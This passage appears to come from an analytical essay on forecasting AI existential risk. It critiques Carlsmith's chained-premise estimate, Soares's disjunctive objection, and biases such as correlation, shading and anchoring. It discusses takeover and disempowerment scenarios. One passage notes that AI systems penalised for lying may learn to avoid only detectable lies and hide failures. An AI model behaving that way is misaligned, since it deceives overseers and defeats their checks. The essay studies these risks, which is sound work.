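How much a wider definition adds depends on what it includes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. It also describes four ways these could start: misaligned systems acting on their own, people misusing AI, failures within organisations, and competition that pushes developers into unsafe deployment. These causes can overlap. For example, competition might weaken the safeguards that would have stopped a misuse.

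They divide the total risk according to whether a civilisation-scale disaster happens. Let C be such a disaster, E any of the three permanent outcomes, and Q the probability of avoiding all three given that the disaster happens. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

The second term covers outcomes such as gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take control back, perhaps while remaining prosperous. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that leaving this term out amounts to assuming its probability is zero. Suppose a forecaster gives the disaster a 10% chance and recovery from it a 70% chance, which makes the first term 3%. If the slow route has a 2% chance, the total is 5%. A forecaster who calculated only the first term would then have a total about 1.7 times the product, even with no mistake in the disaster or recovery probability.

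Carlsmith's chain makes a similar division, because its High-Impact Failures step requires more than $1 trillion of damage. He thinks nearly any power-seeking catastrophe would meet that condition. A gradual loss of control might not, unless the loss itself counts as damage. The chain does not cover misuse at all.

Sienicki and Sienicki give no numerical estimates, so their analysis can't show how large the gap should be. It does show that the expected gap depends on how the holistic question is worded. "Catastrophe from misaligned AI", "extinction caused by AI" and "permanent loss of human control" are different events. Extinction doesn't cover everything in the chain event, which includes disempowerment that leaves people alive. A holistic estimate for extinction could therefore be lower than Carlsmith's product without any inconsistency.

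### Is survival the conjunctive outcome?

Soares has a more radical objection to the chain's structure. In Carlsmith's argument, six things must all go wrong for catastrophe to happen, so humanity survives if any one of them doesn't. Soares thinks instead that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

He starts from the habit of choosing middling probabilities, which shrinks the product of a long chain and raises the estimated chance that at least one step fails. With six steps at 50% each, that chance is 98.4%. A forecaster who is moderately unsure about everything will therefore give a low probability to whichever outcome requires several conditions to all hold.

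Carlsmith tried to guard against framing effects by restating his argument in terms of survival. Humanity avoids this kind of catastrophe if APS systems don't become feasible (35%) or, failing that, if strong incentives are absent (20%), followed by four more conditions at 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%, each applying only if the earlier ones fail. The total chance of survival is again about 95%. Soares replied that this doesn't check the original, because it is the same argument with each probability subtracted from 100%. He suggested comparing it with an argument in which survival requires several conditions to hold together. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and handles it competently. Someone who gave these conditions 50%, 75% and 60%, which Soares said weren't his own numbers, would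 get a 22.5% chance of survival.

He later made the case at more length under the username So8res, in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), where AGI means artificial general intelligence. He wrote that most possible outcomes are ruinous, that avoiding them requires following a narrow course, and that ruin within our lifetimes is more than 90% likely.

Lifland compares the problem to a board game in which players look for positions that make victory fairly secure. He thinks Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask whether a particular set of AI systems will disempower humanity, when they should ask whether the world will reach a state in which nobody deploys such systems. Suppose 20 developers each have a 97% chance of never causing a disaster. If their chances are independent, the probability that all 20 avoid one is 54%. If they all depend on the same safety method,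 which works for everyone or for no one, that probability is 97%.

High-Impact Failures already covers a failure by any of the 20 developers, because it requires only that some deployed systems cause the damage. The number of developers is therefore a good reason to think harder about that premise, but not evidence that the chain omits a route. A forecaster who thought of only one developer would have put the premise's conditional probability too low. Carlsmith accepted that it matters whether the world reaches a state in which nobody deploys dangerous systems, but he objected to estimating the chance of a good future in general, because that would bring in misuse, risks unrelated to AI, and futures that are merely mediocre.

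The weak point in Soares's example is the word "need". The 22.5% probability that all three conditions hold equals the probability of survival only if humanity always survives when they hold and never survives when any of them fails. Carlsmith questioned the second assumption. Humanity has some chance of surviving with less than 20 years to prepare, and researchers who aren't very competent might still solve an easy version of the problem. If humanity always survives when the conditions hold, and has a 50% chance of surviving when at least one fails, the overall chance of survival is about 61%.

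The comparison is still useful because it shows what else someone must believe. A person who accepts both a 5% risk of catastrophe and Soares's three illustrative numbers has to think that humanity would survive at least 94% of the time when one or more of the conditions fails. That may be reasonable, but it is a substantial claim that someone who only multiplied the six premises might never have considered.

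Part of this disagreement concerns omitted routes. In Soares's example, there is a 15% chance of having enough time and an easy alignment problem but a poor research culture (50% × 75% × 40%). Carlsmith's chain leaves out catastrophes in that situation, where alignment is easy but people mishandle it. When alignment is hard, a catastrophe would usually follow the chain, so the question is whether the probabilities of the steps are too low. Soares's own answers suggest that the disagreement is more about these probabilities than about omitted routes. His product for the three-premise version was 77%, and since no probability can exceed 100%, omitted routes could raise it by a factor of 1.3 at most.

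The form of an argument doesn't settle the probability either. *AI doom is not only disjunctive*, a reply to Soares, gives the example of ten conditions that must all hold. If each has a 99% chance, together they have about a 90% chance. The reply accepts that several of Soares's conditions for success are far from certain and somewhat independent of one another, but argues that others are quite likely once the rest have turned out well. A serious account can also put the "ors" on the side of survival. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) start from a two-premise argument, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do they will destroy humanity, and then classify the different ways humanity might survive.

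### Overlooked branches and inflated lists

To estimate s, a forecaster has to judge routes that the chain doesn't mention, and experiments suggest that people do this badly. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they published in 1978 on fault trees, which are diagrams that divide a failure into its possible causes. They asked students to estimate how many of 100 cases of a car failing to start were due to each cause. One group saw six named causes and a category called "all other problems". Other groups saw only three of the six, again with a category for everything else.

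Students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "other". When the researchers removed faults in the starting system, faults in the ignition system and mischief from the tree, "other" should have risen to 46.8% to include them, but it only doubled. The students moved about a fifth of the missing failures into "other" and spread the rest over the three causes they could still see. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged a car less likely to fail to start. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches. In a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust enough.

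Carlsmith's "percentage point or two" corresponds to "all other problems" in the experiment. If he had noticed only a fifth of the omitted risk, the proper allowance would be 5 to 10 points and the gap would be a factor of 2 to 3. But there is no good reason to apply that fraction to him. The experimenters deliberately removed large, familiar causes, while Carlsmith chose premises that he thought captured most of his concern, and he could name routes that those premises missed. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the direction of the error than for its size. Overlooking routes would also lower a holistic estimate made just after working through the chain, so the observed gap could be smaller than it should be.

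Listing the routes separately can instead make the estimate too high. A forecaster who is reluctant to go below 2% for any route will give five routes a total of 10%, even if the correct figures are 0.5% each and 2.5% in total. Longer lists make the total larger, just as longer chains make a product smaller. Routes can also overlap. Someone who adds the risk from competition to the risk from misaligned systems will count a catastrophe twice if competition led a developer to release the misaligned system.

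Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, propose that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Breaking an event into specific possibilities, which they call unpacking, generally raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers it. In one experiment, one group put the chance that a death in the United States was from natural causes at 58%. Another group gave 18% for cancer, 22% for heart attack and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73% for the same deaths.

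Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the same effect in doctors. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital physicians. Those who saw two possible diagnoses gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. Those who saw three more diagnoses gave the three and "none of the above" a combined 69%. The longer list might have reminded the doctors of real possibilities, or naming a possibility might have made it seem more likely than it was. The answers don't show which group was closer to the truth.

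Another experiment did show overestimation. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 expert physicians about a patient who had just had a heart attack. Each physician judged the probability of one of four outcomes, which were dying in hospital, dying later but within a year, living for one to ten years, and living for more than ten years. The average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the averages should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 164%. When medical students considered only survival or death in hospital, the averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%.

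A forecaster who judges routes to AI catastrophe separately and adds up the probabilities could therefore produce a gap well above 1 without finding any real risk outside the chain. The holistic figure may also depend on what the forecaster has just read. On Tversky and Koehler's account, reading a list of routes to catastrophe should raise the figure, and reading a list of ways to survive should lower it.

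### How large a gap omitted routes can explain

Carlsmith's probabilities limit how much the omitted routes could add to his estimate. The chain event has a 94.9% chance of not happening, and the table splits that chance by which premise fails first.

| First premise to fail | Probability | Could AI's power-seeking still cause an existential catastrophe by 2070? |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 35% | Only through systems less capable or less strategic than APS systems |
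| Incentives | 13% | Yes, if developers build APS systems anyway |
| Alignment Difficulty | 31.2% | Yes, through accidental deployment or mishandling of an easy problem |
| High-Impact Failures | 7.3% | Rarely, perhaps through a gradual loss of control |
| Disempowerment | 8.1% | Hardly ever |
| Catastrophe | 0.3% | Hardly ever |

Most of the omitted risk probably comes from the second and third rows, which together have a probability of 44%. If they added one or two percentage points to the total risk, the average risk of catastrophe in those cases would be 2% to 5%, compared with Carlsmith's 25% when the first three premises all hold (65% × 40% × 95%). That difference fits his remark that he would be a lot less worried if he learned that one or more of the premises were false.

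A gap of 2 would require another 5.1 points, which means an average risk of about 12% in those two rows. Someone might believe this, but they would have to think that the absence of strong incentives or of a hard alignment problem only halves the danger. For a gap of 3, the average risk would have to be 23%, almost the same as when the premises hold. Incentives and Alignment Difficulty would then make almost no difference to the risk, so there would be little point in including them in the chain.

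If the chained product and the holistic estimate are both for power-seeking catastrophe by 2070, omitted routes can easily explain a gap of 1.2 to 1.4 for someone with probabilities like Carlsmith's, and might explain a gap of 2. A gap of 3 or more probably needs another explanation as well.

The limit is much looser for forecasters with very small products, particularly if their holistic figure covers every kind of AI catastrophe. Suppose someone's product is 0.1%, the bottom of the range that Carlsmith got from low values for his premises, and they put the risk from misuse and everything else outside the chain at 0.4%. Their total is 0.5%, so the gap is a factor of 5 even though the omitted routes add only 0.4 percentage points.

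## Correlated premises and misjudged conditional probabilities

Omitted routes add to the total risk but don't make the product a bad estimate of the chain event. The product is wrong about that event when a conditional probability is wrong. Carlsmith warns that he may have treated his premises as less correlated than they are and been reluctant to give any of them a very high probability. Critics often treat these two errors as one because both can make the product too low, but they have different causes, and either can also make it too high.

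### Steps that succeed or fail together

Correlation does no harm if each probability takes full account of the earlier steps. It biases the product when a forecaster gives a later step the probability it would have without them. For three steps, the size of the error is

correct product / product of unconditional probabilities = P(B|A)/P(B) × P(C|A and B)/P(C)

Each ratio on the right is above 1 if the earlier steps make the later one more likely, and below 1 if they make it less likely.

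A forecaster might be undecided between two views of AI. On the pessimistic view, each of four steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance, and on the optimistic view each has a 30% chance. She gives each view half her credence, so any one step on its own has a 60% chance. Multiplying the four 60% chances gives 13%. But the probability that all four steps happen is the average of 66% (0.9 to the fourth power) and 0.8% (0.3 to the fourth power), which is 33%. The table shows the conditional probabilities she should have used.

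| Step | Credence in the pessimistic view before this step | Correct conditional probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 45% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 38% |
| 4 | 96% | 88% | 33% |

No step in this example causes another, and the steps are independent under each view. They are correlated only because the forecaster doesn't know which view is right, and every step that happens is evidence for the pessimistic one. A forecaster who looks for causal links, finds none and uses 60% for every step will therefore get the wrong answer. If her holistic estimate is the correct 33%, it will be 2.6 times her chained product. With six steps instead of four, the product of the unconditional probabilities is 4.7%, the right answer is 27%, and the gap is a factor of 5.7.

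Partial updating leaves part of the error. If she moves each of the last three probabilities only halfway from 60% to its correct value, the product is 22% and the gap is 1.5. Yudkowsky suspected partial updating was the mistake in the forecast that gave Trump a 2% chance of winning the nomination.

The two views in the example differ a lot, by a factor of three at every step. Carlsmith's and Lifland's estimates are a more realistic pair. They agree on the first and last premises, and Lifland gives higher probabilities to the four in between. Their products are 5.1% and 30%, so a reader who thinks each of them equally likely to be right should put the chain event at the average, 17.6%. Averaging their numbers premise by premise and then multiplying gives 14%, which is lower by a factor of only 1.25, although their products differ by a factor of six. Uncertainty about whose outlook is right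 can therefore explain a gap of a factor of 2 or 3 in a chain of this length only if the outlooks are further apart than these, or if the forecaster also ignores other links between the premises.

There is some evidence that Carlsmith adjusted his probabilities for earlier premises. In the three-premise version of his argument, he lowers Alignment Difficulty from 40% to 35%. That version doesn't assume strong incentives, and without them he expects fewer dangerous systems to look attractive enough to deploy. Given his 80% for Incentives, the overall 35% implies a probability of about 15% when incentives are weak. Using the 35% by mistake in the six-premise chain would have lowered the product from 5.1% to 4.5%. The later premises are harder to check because he published no unconditional numbers for them.

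He also tried a rough model that drew each premise's probability from a range of values, and noted that it missed some kinds of correlation. If the model draws the values independently, it will often pair a pessimistic value for one premise with an optimistic value for another. But a person whose general outlook is too optimistic will probably be too optimistic about several premises at once, so the product is more uncertain than such a model suggests.

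### When "conditional" probabilities reuse the same evidence

A forecaster can intend to condition on the earlier steps and still fail to do it. The philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, described five ways humanity might avoid a catastrophe from misaligned AI: nobody ever builds superintelligent agents (10%), ordinary training makes them safe (70%), better alignment methods make them safe (70%), a near miss leads humanity to shut them down (60%), or they turn out to be unable to overpower humanity (20%). Each percentage assumes the earlier ways have failed, so the chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and answered that he was explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages.

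Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that announcing this doesn't make the numbers conditional. One of the blogger's reasons for optimism about better alignment methods is that developers can direct a system's drives through reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards for good behaviour. But the third stage matters only if such training has already failed, so the blogger has counted one reason for optimism twice. Harms sees the same problem with the hope that researchers will notice an AI system scheming. If noticing leads people to stop building such systems or to shut them down, that hope belongs to the first or fourth stage.

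The error could be large. Suppose there is a 75% chance that alignment is easy and a 25% chance that it is hard. Suppose also that ordinary training and better methods each have a 10% chance of failing if alignment is easy and a 90% chance if it is hard. Considered alone, each approach has a 30% chance of failing, as in the blogger's estimate. But if ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably hard, and the chance that the better methods also fail is 70%. Replacing the second 30% with 70% raises the result from 2.6% to 6%.

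Whether a correction that large is right depends on how similar the methods are. Bentham's Bulldog also lists interpretability (examining what goes on inside a model) and lie detectors for AI. These might work where rewarding good behaviour had failed, so the failure of ordinary training would be weaker evidence that they would fail too. Harms doubts this, because he thinks interpretability is much harder than the review suggests. They disagree about the conditional probability of a particular stage. Merging the second and third stages into one with a 91% chance of success (1 − 0.3 × 0.3) wouldn't settle that, because it would leave the final number unchanged and hide the assumption behind it.

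### Failures that provoke a correction

Earlier steps can also make later ones less likely. Suppose a damaging AI accident and a permanent loss of human control each have a 50% chance when considered alone. If an accident provokes a clampdown that cuts the chance of losing control to 20%, the probability of both is 50% × 20%, or 10%. Multiplying the unconditional numbers gives 25%. A correct holistic estimate of 10% would therefore give a gap of 0.4 (10% ÷ 25%).

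The same numbers can produce a gap in the opposite direction. If the overall chance of losing control is 50%, the chance given no accident must be 80%, so the probability of losing control with no prior accident is 40%. The chain omits this route, which is four times as likely as the chain event. Someone who compares the 25% product with a 50% estimate for losing control by any route will see a twofold gap and may think the product is too low, when it is 2.5 times too high for the event it describes.

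How often early AI failures would lead to such a correction is disputed. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to misbehave in ways people can catch, and he thinks serious incidents could lead to recalls, regulation, international agreements or even bans. He points out that accidents contributed to reductions in the use of nuclear power, and that societies have held back from human cloning. He also gives three reasons why warnings might not be enough:

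- People may notice a problem without solving it. Penalising a system for lying might teach it to avoid only the lies that people would detect.
- More capable systems are better at predicting what will get caught, so visible failures may become rarer even if the systems are no safer.
- Some developers will carry on anyway, because they think the risk is smaller or are more willing to take it.

His comparison is with climate change, where the first calculations of the greenhouse effect date from 1896 and the problem is still getting worse.

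Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of their book's online supplement, they call it a fantasy that a large enough shock would suddenly bring the world to its senses, and suggest that the response might resemble the one to COVID. A 2026 post, *Warning Shots: A Theory*, argues that a disaster may not be necessary. Its author reports that concern has grown very quickly since the start of 2026, and thinks job losses could also create the political will to stop AI.

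These two positions imply very different levels of risk, but in both, an accident makes less difference than in the correction example. The chance of losing control is high with or without an accident if people respond badly either way, and low if they respond well either way. The correction example depends on people responding only after an accident. A forecaster can therefore be very optimistic about humanity's response and still have little reason to expect the unconditional product to be too high.

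By the time AI systems have caused over $1 trillion of damage, as Carlsmith's fourth premise requires, people have probably responded inadequately to smaller incidents, which is a reason to raise the probability of Disempowerment. But the damage is also a bigger warning than any before it, which is a reason to lower that probability. Carlsmith's 40% reflects both considerations. Without knowing which is stronger, one can't say whether ignoring the earlier premises would make the estimate for this step too high or too low.

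### Shading towards the middle

A forecaster can understand the correlations perfectly and still report badly calibrated numbers. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the events they call 80% likely happen. The relevant calibration error here is shading, the habit of choosing probabilities too close to 50%.

Shading lowers a product of high probabilities and raises a product of low ones. Six steps that should each get 95% have a 74% chance of all happening, but if the forecaster reports 85% for each, the product is 38%. Two steps that should each get 5% have a 0.25% chance of both happening, but reporting 15% for each gives 2.25%, which is nine times too high.

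In both cases, shading moves the number 10 percentage points towards 50%, but the proportional effects are very different. Going from 95% to 85% cuts a step by about a tenth, while going from 5% to 15% triples it, so one low step shaded in this way offsets almost ten high ones. The number of stages in a chain is therefore a poor guide to the direction of the error unless one also knows how low the lowest probabilities should be.

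Carlsmith's numbers are on both sides of 50%, so shading affects their product less than the length of his chain might suggest. In both examples, shading shrinks the distance from 50% by two-ninths. Undoing that shading for his first five premises would turn 65%, 80%, 40%, 65% and 40% into about 69%, 89%, 37%, 69% and 37%. If the last premise stays at 95%, the product rises only from 5.1% to 5.6%. A general habit of caution therefore doesn't explain why Carlsmith's figure would be several times too low. Someone who thinks it is needs a reason to give particular premises much higher probabilities than he did.

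Harms gives an example in which multiplying makes a catastrophe look too likely. To survive the next hundred years with superintelligent AI, humanity has to survive each year in turn. A forecaster who knows little about 2093 in particular might think a 99% chance of surviving it is reasonable and use that figure for every year, which gives a 63% chance of extinction within the century. If the right figure were 99.9%, less than one percentage point higher, the chance of extinction would be about 10%. Survival in one year is also correlated with survival in the next. A humanity that had survived until 2092 would probably have found a stable way to live with AI, which should make 2093 much safer than an average year.

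Forecasters can also shade the direct judgment, which can reverse the gap. In the example with two 5% steps, an accurate holistic estimate of 0.25% and a product of 2.25% give a gap of one-ninth. If the forecaster shades the holistic estimate by the same rule, it rises to about 11% and the gap becomes 5. With the six 95% steps, a shaded holistic estimate of 68% and a product of 38% give a gap of 1.8. A forecaster who shades every estimate can thus have a gap above 1 whether the product is too low or too high, because only the product is shrunk by repeated multiplication.

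### Updating too far

Forecasters can also infer too much from the earlier steps. In the example with the pessimistic and optimistic views, someone might decide after the first step that the pessimistic view must be right and give each remaining step 90%. The product is then 44% instead of 33%, and a correct holistic estimate gives a gap of 0.76. The first step was good evidence for the pessimistic view, but it left a 25% chance that the optimistic view was correct.

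A detailed story makes this mistake more likely, because people usually picture the version of an early step that leads to disaster. Carlsmith's High-Impact Failures premise holds even if the damage barely exceeds $1 trillion and people then contain it. A forecaster who pictures a much larger failure, with AI systems already spreading out of control, will give Disempowerment a higher probability than the premise supports. Warnings about the multiple-stage fallacy could also inflate the probabilities of later steps, if a forecaster who fears updating too little sets them all close to certainty.

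### Transformative AGI by 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 Is Less Than 1% Likely* shows how hard these errors are to diagnose in practice. In it, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023) multiplied ten probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it, to estimate the chance that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable human work, at human cost or less, within 20 years. Their estimate concerns when the technology arrives, so it is closer to Carlsmith's Timelines premise than to his whole argument. Expensive superhuman AI would not count, nor would cheap AI that is good at only some tasks.

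| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of a human worker | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and produce them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
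| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

In a comment under the post, one critic called the argument unnecessarily conjunctive. He compared it to claiming that the sum of five normally distributed quantities has a one in 32 chance of being above its average, because each of the five has to be above its own average. The right answer is one in two, because a high value for one quantity can make up for low values of others. Similarly, much better algorithms could make up for slower progress in hardware.

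Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they multiply conditional probabilities. They said their unconditional figures for some steps would be far lower, because they expect progress towards AGI to speed up the later steps. This is a good answer to the charge that they ignored correlation altogether, but it doesn't fully answer the analogy. If the five quantities are independent, each has a 50% chance of being above average regardless of the others, and one in 32 is the correct probability that all five are. The mistake in the analogy is to treat that event as necessary, which better conditional probabilities can't fix.

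Whether the chain contains that mistake depends on how its steps are defined. The cost step requires only that running costs fall below $25 an hour, which could happen through better algorithms, better hardware or both. The critic later acknowledged that the essay discusses AI becoming much more efficient than the brain, and withdrew part of his objection. He still wanted to know what the 60% and 40% for the earlier steps represented if the cost step already covered so much of the uncertainty about algorithms.

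The last five steps have a clearer problem, because some of the risks they cover would be smaller if the earlier steps had succeeded. A war over Taiwan would matter much less if the world had already expanded chip production as much as the fifth step requires, because more of the factories would probably be elsewhere. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accepted that their war estimate might rely too heavily on where chips come from today. Heavy regulation is also less likely if the technology has advanced that quickly. Yet raising the probability of avoiding derailment by war to 90% and by regulation to 85% increases the total only from 0.4% to 0.6%, and removing all five risks increases it to 1.1%. The chain also has no steps for surprises that would speed up progress, such as an international race. If such surprises had even a 3% chance of making up for progress that was otherwise too slow, the total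 would be above 3%.

Shading can't explain the low result either. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that reaching 10% would require probabilities that feel unreasonably high, which might suggest a reluctance to use high numbers. Ten equal steps would each need a probability of 79% to give 10%, compared with 58% to give their own result. But undoing the amount of shading in the earlier examples would lower the 16% for running costs to about 6%, which would outweigh the increases in the higher steps. The result would be about 0.24%, even if the three steps at 90% or more were raised to certainty.

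They may not have adjusted enough for a cause that would affect several technical steps together. The critic's main candidate was AI that automates research, which could then produce better algorithms, cheaper computing and better robots. If this happened and each of the five technical steps then had an 80% chance, all five together would have a 33% chance. Anyone who gives that scenario a 20% chance must give the five steps together at least 6.6% (20% × 33%), before counting other scenarios. The 1.1% in the table is consistent only with giving that scenario a chance of about 3% or less.

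Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that automated research would help so much because, they argued, AI has to learn many tasks through slow and expensive interaction with the real world. Self-driving systems, for example, had taken longer to learn to drive than human teenagers, despite enormous investment. They considered confidence in rapid self-improvement the more extreme position. This is a disagreement about AI, so a reader who agrees with them need not conclude that multiplying probabilities biased their estimate.

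A chain of ten steps can give a high probability if the deadline is later. For 2100, the technical steps might have chances of 95%, 95%, 80%, 90% and 95%. Wars and depressions usually delay technology without stopping it, so the chance of getting past all five disruptions might be 90%. These invented values multiply to 56%. But a reasonable answer for 2100 wouldn't show that the correlations were right for 2043. Learning that earlier steps succeeded can raise a 95% chance by a factor of 1.05 at most, while the 16% for running costs in the 2043 estimate has far more room to rise.

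By late 2026, the first step, finding the algorithms, looked much more likely than 60%, at least for work done on computers, although the chain also requires cheap robots and AI that can learn physical jobs. The chain gives transformative AGI by 2043 a probability of 0.7% once the first step has happened, and 1.7% once the first two have. Someone who finds 1.7% absurdly low has a reason to think the later conditional probabilities were too low from the start. But they should first set aside what else they have learned since 2023, especially about when the first step would happen. The original probabilities had to cover worlds in which researchers found the algorithms in 2041, and finding them in the 2020s leaves much more time for the later steps.

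### The gap each error predicts

Each of these errors should produce a different pattern in a forecaster's same-event gap. The table assumes that the direct judgment of the chain event is correct.

| Error in the steps | Product | Same-event gap | Where the error is largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring that earlier steps make later ones more likely | Too low | Above 1 | Later steps; it grows with the length of the chain |
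| Ignoring that earlier steps provoke a correction | Too high | Below 1 | The steps just after a visible failure |
| Shading high probabilities down | Too low | Above 1 | Any step that is nearly certain, including the first |
| Shading low probabilities up | Too high | Below 1 | The least likely steps |
| Updating too far on earlier steps | Too high | Below 1, if the steps support one another | Later steps |

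Shading can distort the first probability, but ignoring correlation can't, because there is no earlier step to condition on. If someone's first probability is accurate and the later ones are increasingly too low, neglected correlation is the more likely cause. If a nearly certain first step is already too low, shading is at least part of the problem. A forecaster who makes several of these errors can still have a gap of 1. In the four-step example, someone who shaded the first probability from 60% to 46% and then gave the other three 90% would get the correct product, about 33%, even though all four probabilities are wrong.

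## Holistic figures derived from the product

A gap between a chained product and a holistic estimate of the same event can reveal an error in the steps only if the forecaster makes the holistic estimate independently of the product. Most of the people who reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy seem not to have done this. They gave six conditional probabilities and an overall figure, but the overall figure was usually the product, rounded, so it would have agreed with the steps even if they were wrong.

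### Experiments on anchoring

A forecaster who tries to make a fresh holistic estimate may still stay close to a number already in mind. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated this anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel. Participants then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from that number. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen a 10 and 45% among people who had seen a 65. Paying participants for accuracy didn't reduce the effect. The medians differed by 20 points and the starting numbers by 55, so about 36% of the difference between two irrelevant numbers carried over into the estimates.

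In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and gave a median answer of 2,250. The other saw the same numbers in ascending order and gave a median answer of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had time for only the first few multiplications and adjusted too little from the partial result.

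Their answers were too low because a product of whole numbers grows with each step. A product of probabilities shrinks, so the same habit should make an estimate too high. Carlsmith's product is 52% after two premises and 20.8% after three, and reaches 5.1% only at the end. Someone who worked through the first few steps and guessed the rest would probably stop above 5.1%. Tversky and Kahneman explain Bar-Hillel's marble bets similarly, saying that people start from the chance of a single draw and adjust too little for the repetitions. The effect of anchoring on a gap therefore depends on the anchor, because starting from the separate steps raises a direct estimate, while starting from the finished product moves the estimate closer to that product.

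### How one figure can depend on the other

A forecaster may multiply the steps and report the result as the holistic estimate. The gap is then 1, apart from rounding, even if every step is wrong.

A forecaster may also start from the product and adjust it too little. Let g be the gap she would have if she judged the chain event without knowing the product, and suppose that knowing it moves her judgment a fraction w of the way towards it. Her reported figure is then w times the product plus (1 − w) times her unanchored judgment. Dividing by the product gives

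observed gap = w + (1 − w) × g

and subtracting 1 from both sides gives

observed gap − 1 = (1 − w) × (g − 1)

If w is between 0 and 1, the observed gap is on the same side of 1 as g, but closer to 1. If w is 0.36, as in the wheel experiment, a gap of 3 shrinks to 2.3 and a gap of a third rises to 0.57. A forecaster's own product seems far more relevant to her than a number on a wheel, so w could well be higher. If w is 0.9, a gap of 3 shrinks to 1.2, which is easy to mistake for noise.

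A second anchor can reverse the gap, which anchoring on the product can't do by itself. Suppose a reviewer's product is 2% and her unanchored judgment is 1.5%, a gap of 0.75. If she sees somebody else's estimate of 5% and moves a third of the way towards it, she reports 2.7%, and her gap becomes 1.3. Overcorrecting for the multiple-stage fallacy could have the same effect.

The step estimates can also depend on the overall view. Someone who already thinks the risk is about 5% may choose probabilities that multiply to 5%, or go back and change them when the product looks wrong. Raising each of six steps from 50% to 61% raises the product from 1.6% to 5%, and it is easy to find a reason for any one of those changes. Such revision can be reasonable, because a forecaster who notices two inconsistent numbers ought to revise at least one. But once the two agree, the gap no longer provides any information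 about her original step estimates.

### The reviewers' questionnaire

*Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains the reviews, Carlsmith's replies and a table of everyone's probabilities. Later additions brought the number of reviews to twelve, two of them anonymous. Open Philanthropy chose some reviewers because it expected them to be either more worried or less worried than Carlsmith, and others to find out how thoughtful people from different backgrounds would react, so the reviewers were not a random sample.

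The form they filled in, Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, took them through the argument in this order:

1. They read the report, which includes Carlsmith's own probabilities.
2. They gave a probability for each premise, conditional on the earlier ones.
3. They read a list of Carlsmith's six probabilities, his total of about 5%, and his low and high totals of about 0.1% and 40%.
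4. They gave their own rough estimate of the chance that all six premises would turn out true by 2070, ending in existential catastrophe.

The last question is about the chain event, so a difference between its answer and the product would be a same-event gap. That makes it a better comparison than most, where the overall figure also covers other routes. But reviewers reached this question after writing down six numbers and had just seen Carlsmith multiply his, so they may have answered by multiplying theirs. Open Philanthropy didn't ask them not to, and multiplying was a reasonable way to answer. Asking for the overall figure first would have prevented this.

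Ben Garfinkel, who studies arguments about AI risk, answered, "My answers imply a probability of .4%." Lifland wrote out the multiplication and gave its result, 30%, although he put the risk from AI of any kind somewhat higher. *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), Leopold Aschenbrenner's completed copy of the form, gives two totals, both products. He got about 1.3% by combining Carlsmith's 65% for Timelines with his own views on the other premises, and about 0.5% by using his own 25% for Timelines instead.

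Carlsmith's numbers may have influenced the steps as well. Aschenbrenner explicitly accepted three of them, 80% for Incentives, 40% for Alignment Difficulty and 65% for High-Impact Failures. But copying doesn't seem to have been common. Among the nine reviewers who gave a number for every premise, 8 of the 54 numbers match Carlsmith's, and three of those eight are Aschenbrenner's. Their totals don't cluster around 5% either. A weaker influence would be hard to detect, because nobody knows what the reviewers would have answered before reading the report. One reader who worked through the premises in the comments under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* admitted having "hopelessly anchored on almost everything".

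### Eight gaps close to 1

The table compares the product of each reviewer's six probabilities with the overall figure that the reviewer stated.

| Reviewer | Chained product | Stated overall figure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 0.52% | 0.5% | 0.96 |
| Garfinkel | 0.41% | 0.4% | 0.99 |
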